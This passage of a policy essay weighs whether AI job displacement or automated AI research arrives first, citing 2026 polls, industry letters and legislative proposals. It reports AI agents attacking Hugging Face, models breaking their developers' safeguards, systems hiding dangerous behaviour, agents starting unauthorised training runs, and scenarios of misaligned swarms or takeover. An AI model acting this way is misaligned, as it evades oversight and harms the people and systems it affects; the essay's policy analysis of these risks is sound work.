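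Other polls get higher numbers because their questions are milder. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned, which is close to the ABC result.

People who worry about jobs don't seem to care less about safety. Those who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and concern about jobs is especially strong among people who want the government to restrict AI. This suggests job losses would increase support for limits, although a general distrust of technology could explain both the concern about jobs and the support for restrictions.

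In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But respondents could call both highly important, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if Congress had time for only one.

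Many Americans already support limits on AI development. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. When a Politico poll that month asked more directly about a pause, 48% favoured one and 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

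Support in polls may not produce laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader says AI will be a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Mass unemployment might still turn a popular opinion into one that politicians can't ignore.

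### Why people called for a slowdown in 2026

The main calls for action from inside the AI industry had almost nothing to do with job losses. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. It doesn't mention jobs or any particular incident. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing development, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

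The letter came out shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its phrase "emerging risks" could cover such incidents. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers would think of today's security problems, while many signatories meant AI that could replace humanity.

Amodei (2026) made his own call for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although he had earlier warned of mass unemployment, he listed economic disruption only as one of AI's risks, not as a reason to slow down.

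Researchers who left Anthropic around then gave similar reasons. Jacob Coxon warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and Joe Benton thought the companies were investing too little in safety, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stronger proposal in Congress the same month. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke their developers' safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

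So the alarm of 2026 didn't depend on mass unemployment, though it depended partly on visible misbehaviour by AI systems. On a silent path where dangerous systems hid their behaviour, neither job losses nor incidents would warn the public, who would have to rely on what AI companies disclosed about their own research.

### Policies if displacement comes first

Wage insurance suits the early stage of displacement, when workers can still find other jobs but often at lower pay. It does nothing for people whom no employer will hire. If a woman who earned $60,000 takes a job at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays her $10,000 a year. AI Frontiers reports that an American wage insurance programme raised people's chances of being employed by an estimated 8% to 17%, and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

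Lasting unemployment would require a different source of income and a different tax system, because wage taxes would raise less just as more people needed help. AI Frontiers describes proposals to tax consumption, to tax the most profitable multinationals at higher rates, or to tax AI use directly. Governments could also take shares in AI companies and pay citizens dividends. Unlike a basic income, which politicians have to keep supporting, shares give people property that can grow in value.

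Autor and Thompson think even an ambitious scheme would take several decades to spread ownership of capital widely, so they want governments to begin experimenting now. If mass displacement takes only a few years, governments that waited for it to begin would act too late. None of these policies would prevent a takeover, after which human property rights might be worthless.

### Policies if automated research comes first

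If AI research is automated before most jobs, outside evaluation and limits on research matter more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation in November:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- **Mandatory tests.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a dangerous model.
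- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would get roughly the same access as employees to companies' safety practices.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
- **Limits on the industry's pace.** Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across all companies.

How much a waiting period slows AI progress depends heavily on its length. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for its own models. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a new generation of models every 120 days, and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait would cut the number of generations per year by about 10%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 33% to 43%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. This supports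 Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project argue, more fundamentally, that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so testing models one by one could legitimize dangerous development. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's proposal but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. He says the only federal bill the company has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

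Some safeguards could work without slowing research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers continue to understand how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI does more of the work. It also recommends that developers be able to detect AI agents that misuse the company's computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

### What helps under either order?

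Better information helps whichever threshold comes first. Embedded evaluators could report how much AI research is automated. Their reports would warn safety officials directly and give labour ministries an early sign of what AI may soon do in offices. Governments could combine these reports with better employment data. AI Frontiers also recommends building faster payment systems, since weak ones delayed relief during the COVID-19 pandemic.

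Mandatory testing of AI models is another good choice, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous whatever the unemployment rate. Tools that help governments understand AI and keep agreements with one another are also a good choice, and Forethought would like to have them early on any path.

Acting late is also likely to be harder to recover from after losing control of AI than after mass layoffs. If a government starts income support a year after mass layoffs begin, the delay causes great hardship but the payments can still help, whereas a year after losing control of AI it may be unable to do anything. This is a reason to put safety measures in place early, even if displacement is more likely to come first, while preparing income support that can expand when people need it.

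### Could policy change the order?

Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order quite a lot. Governments and funders could speed up AI tools for coordination and safety research, so people have them before superintelligence arrives. A waiting period for automated research would also tend to delay the intelligence explosion while businesses kept adopting existing models, so economic change would be more likely to come first.

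Policies to protect workers could reduce the warning before an intelligence explosion. If a tax on AI use or a ban on replacing certain workers slowed adoption but left AI companies free to automate their own research, the economy would change less before the explosion. Rules that blocked only commercial releases could have the same effect, because companies could keep using their best models internally. Amodei's proposal avoids this because it also covers internal use.

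Policy can only partly separate the thresholds for mass labour displacement and transformative AI, because the same models do office work and AI research. Revenue from selling AI to businesses also helps pay for the next round of research. A government that encouraged rapid adoption in the hope of getting an economic warning first might therefore make both thresholds arrive sooner.
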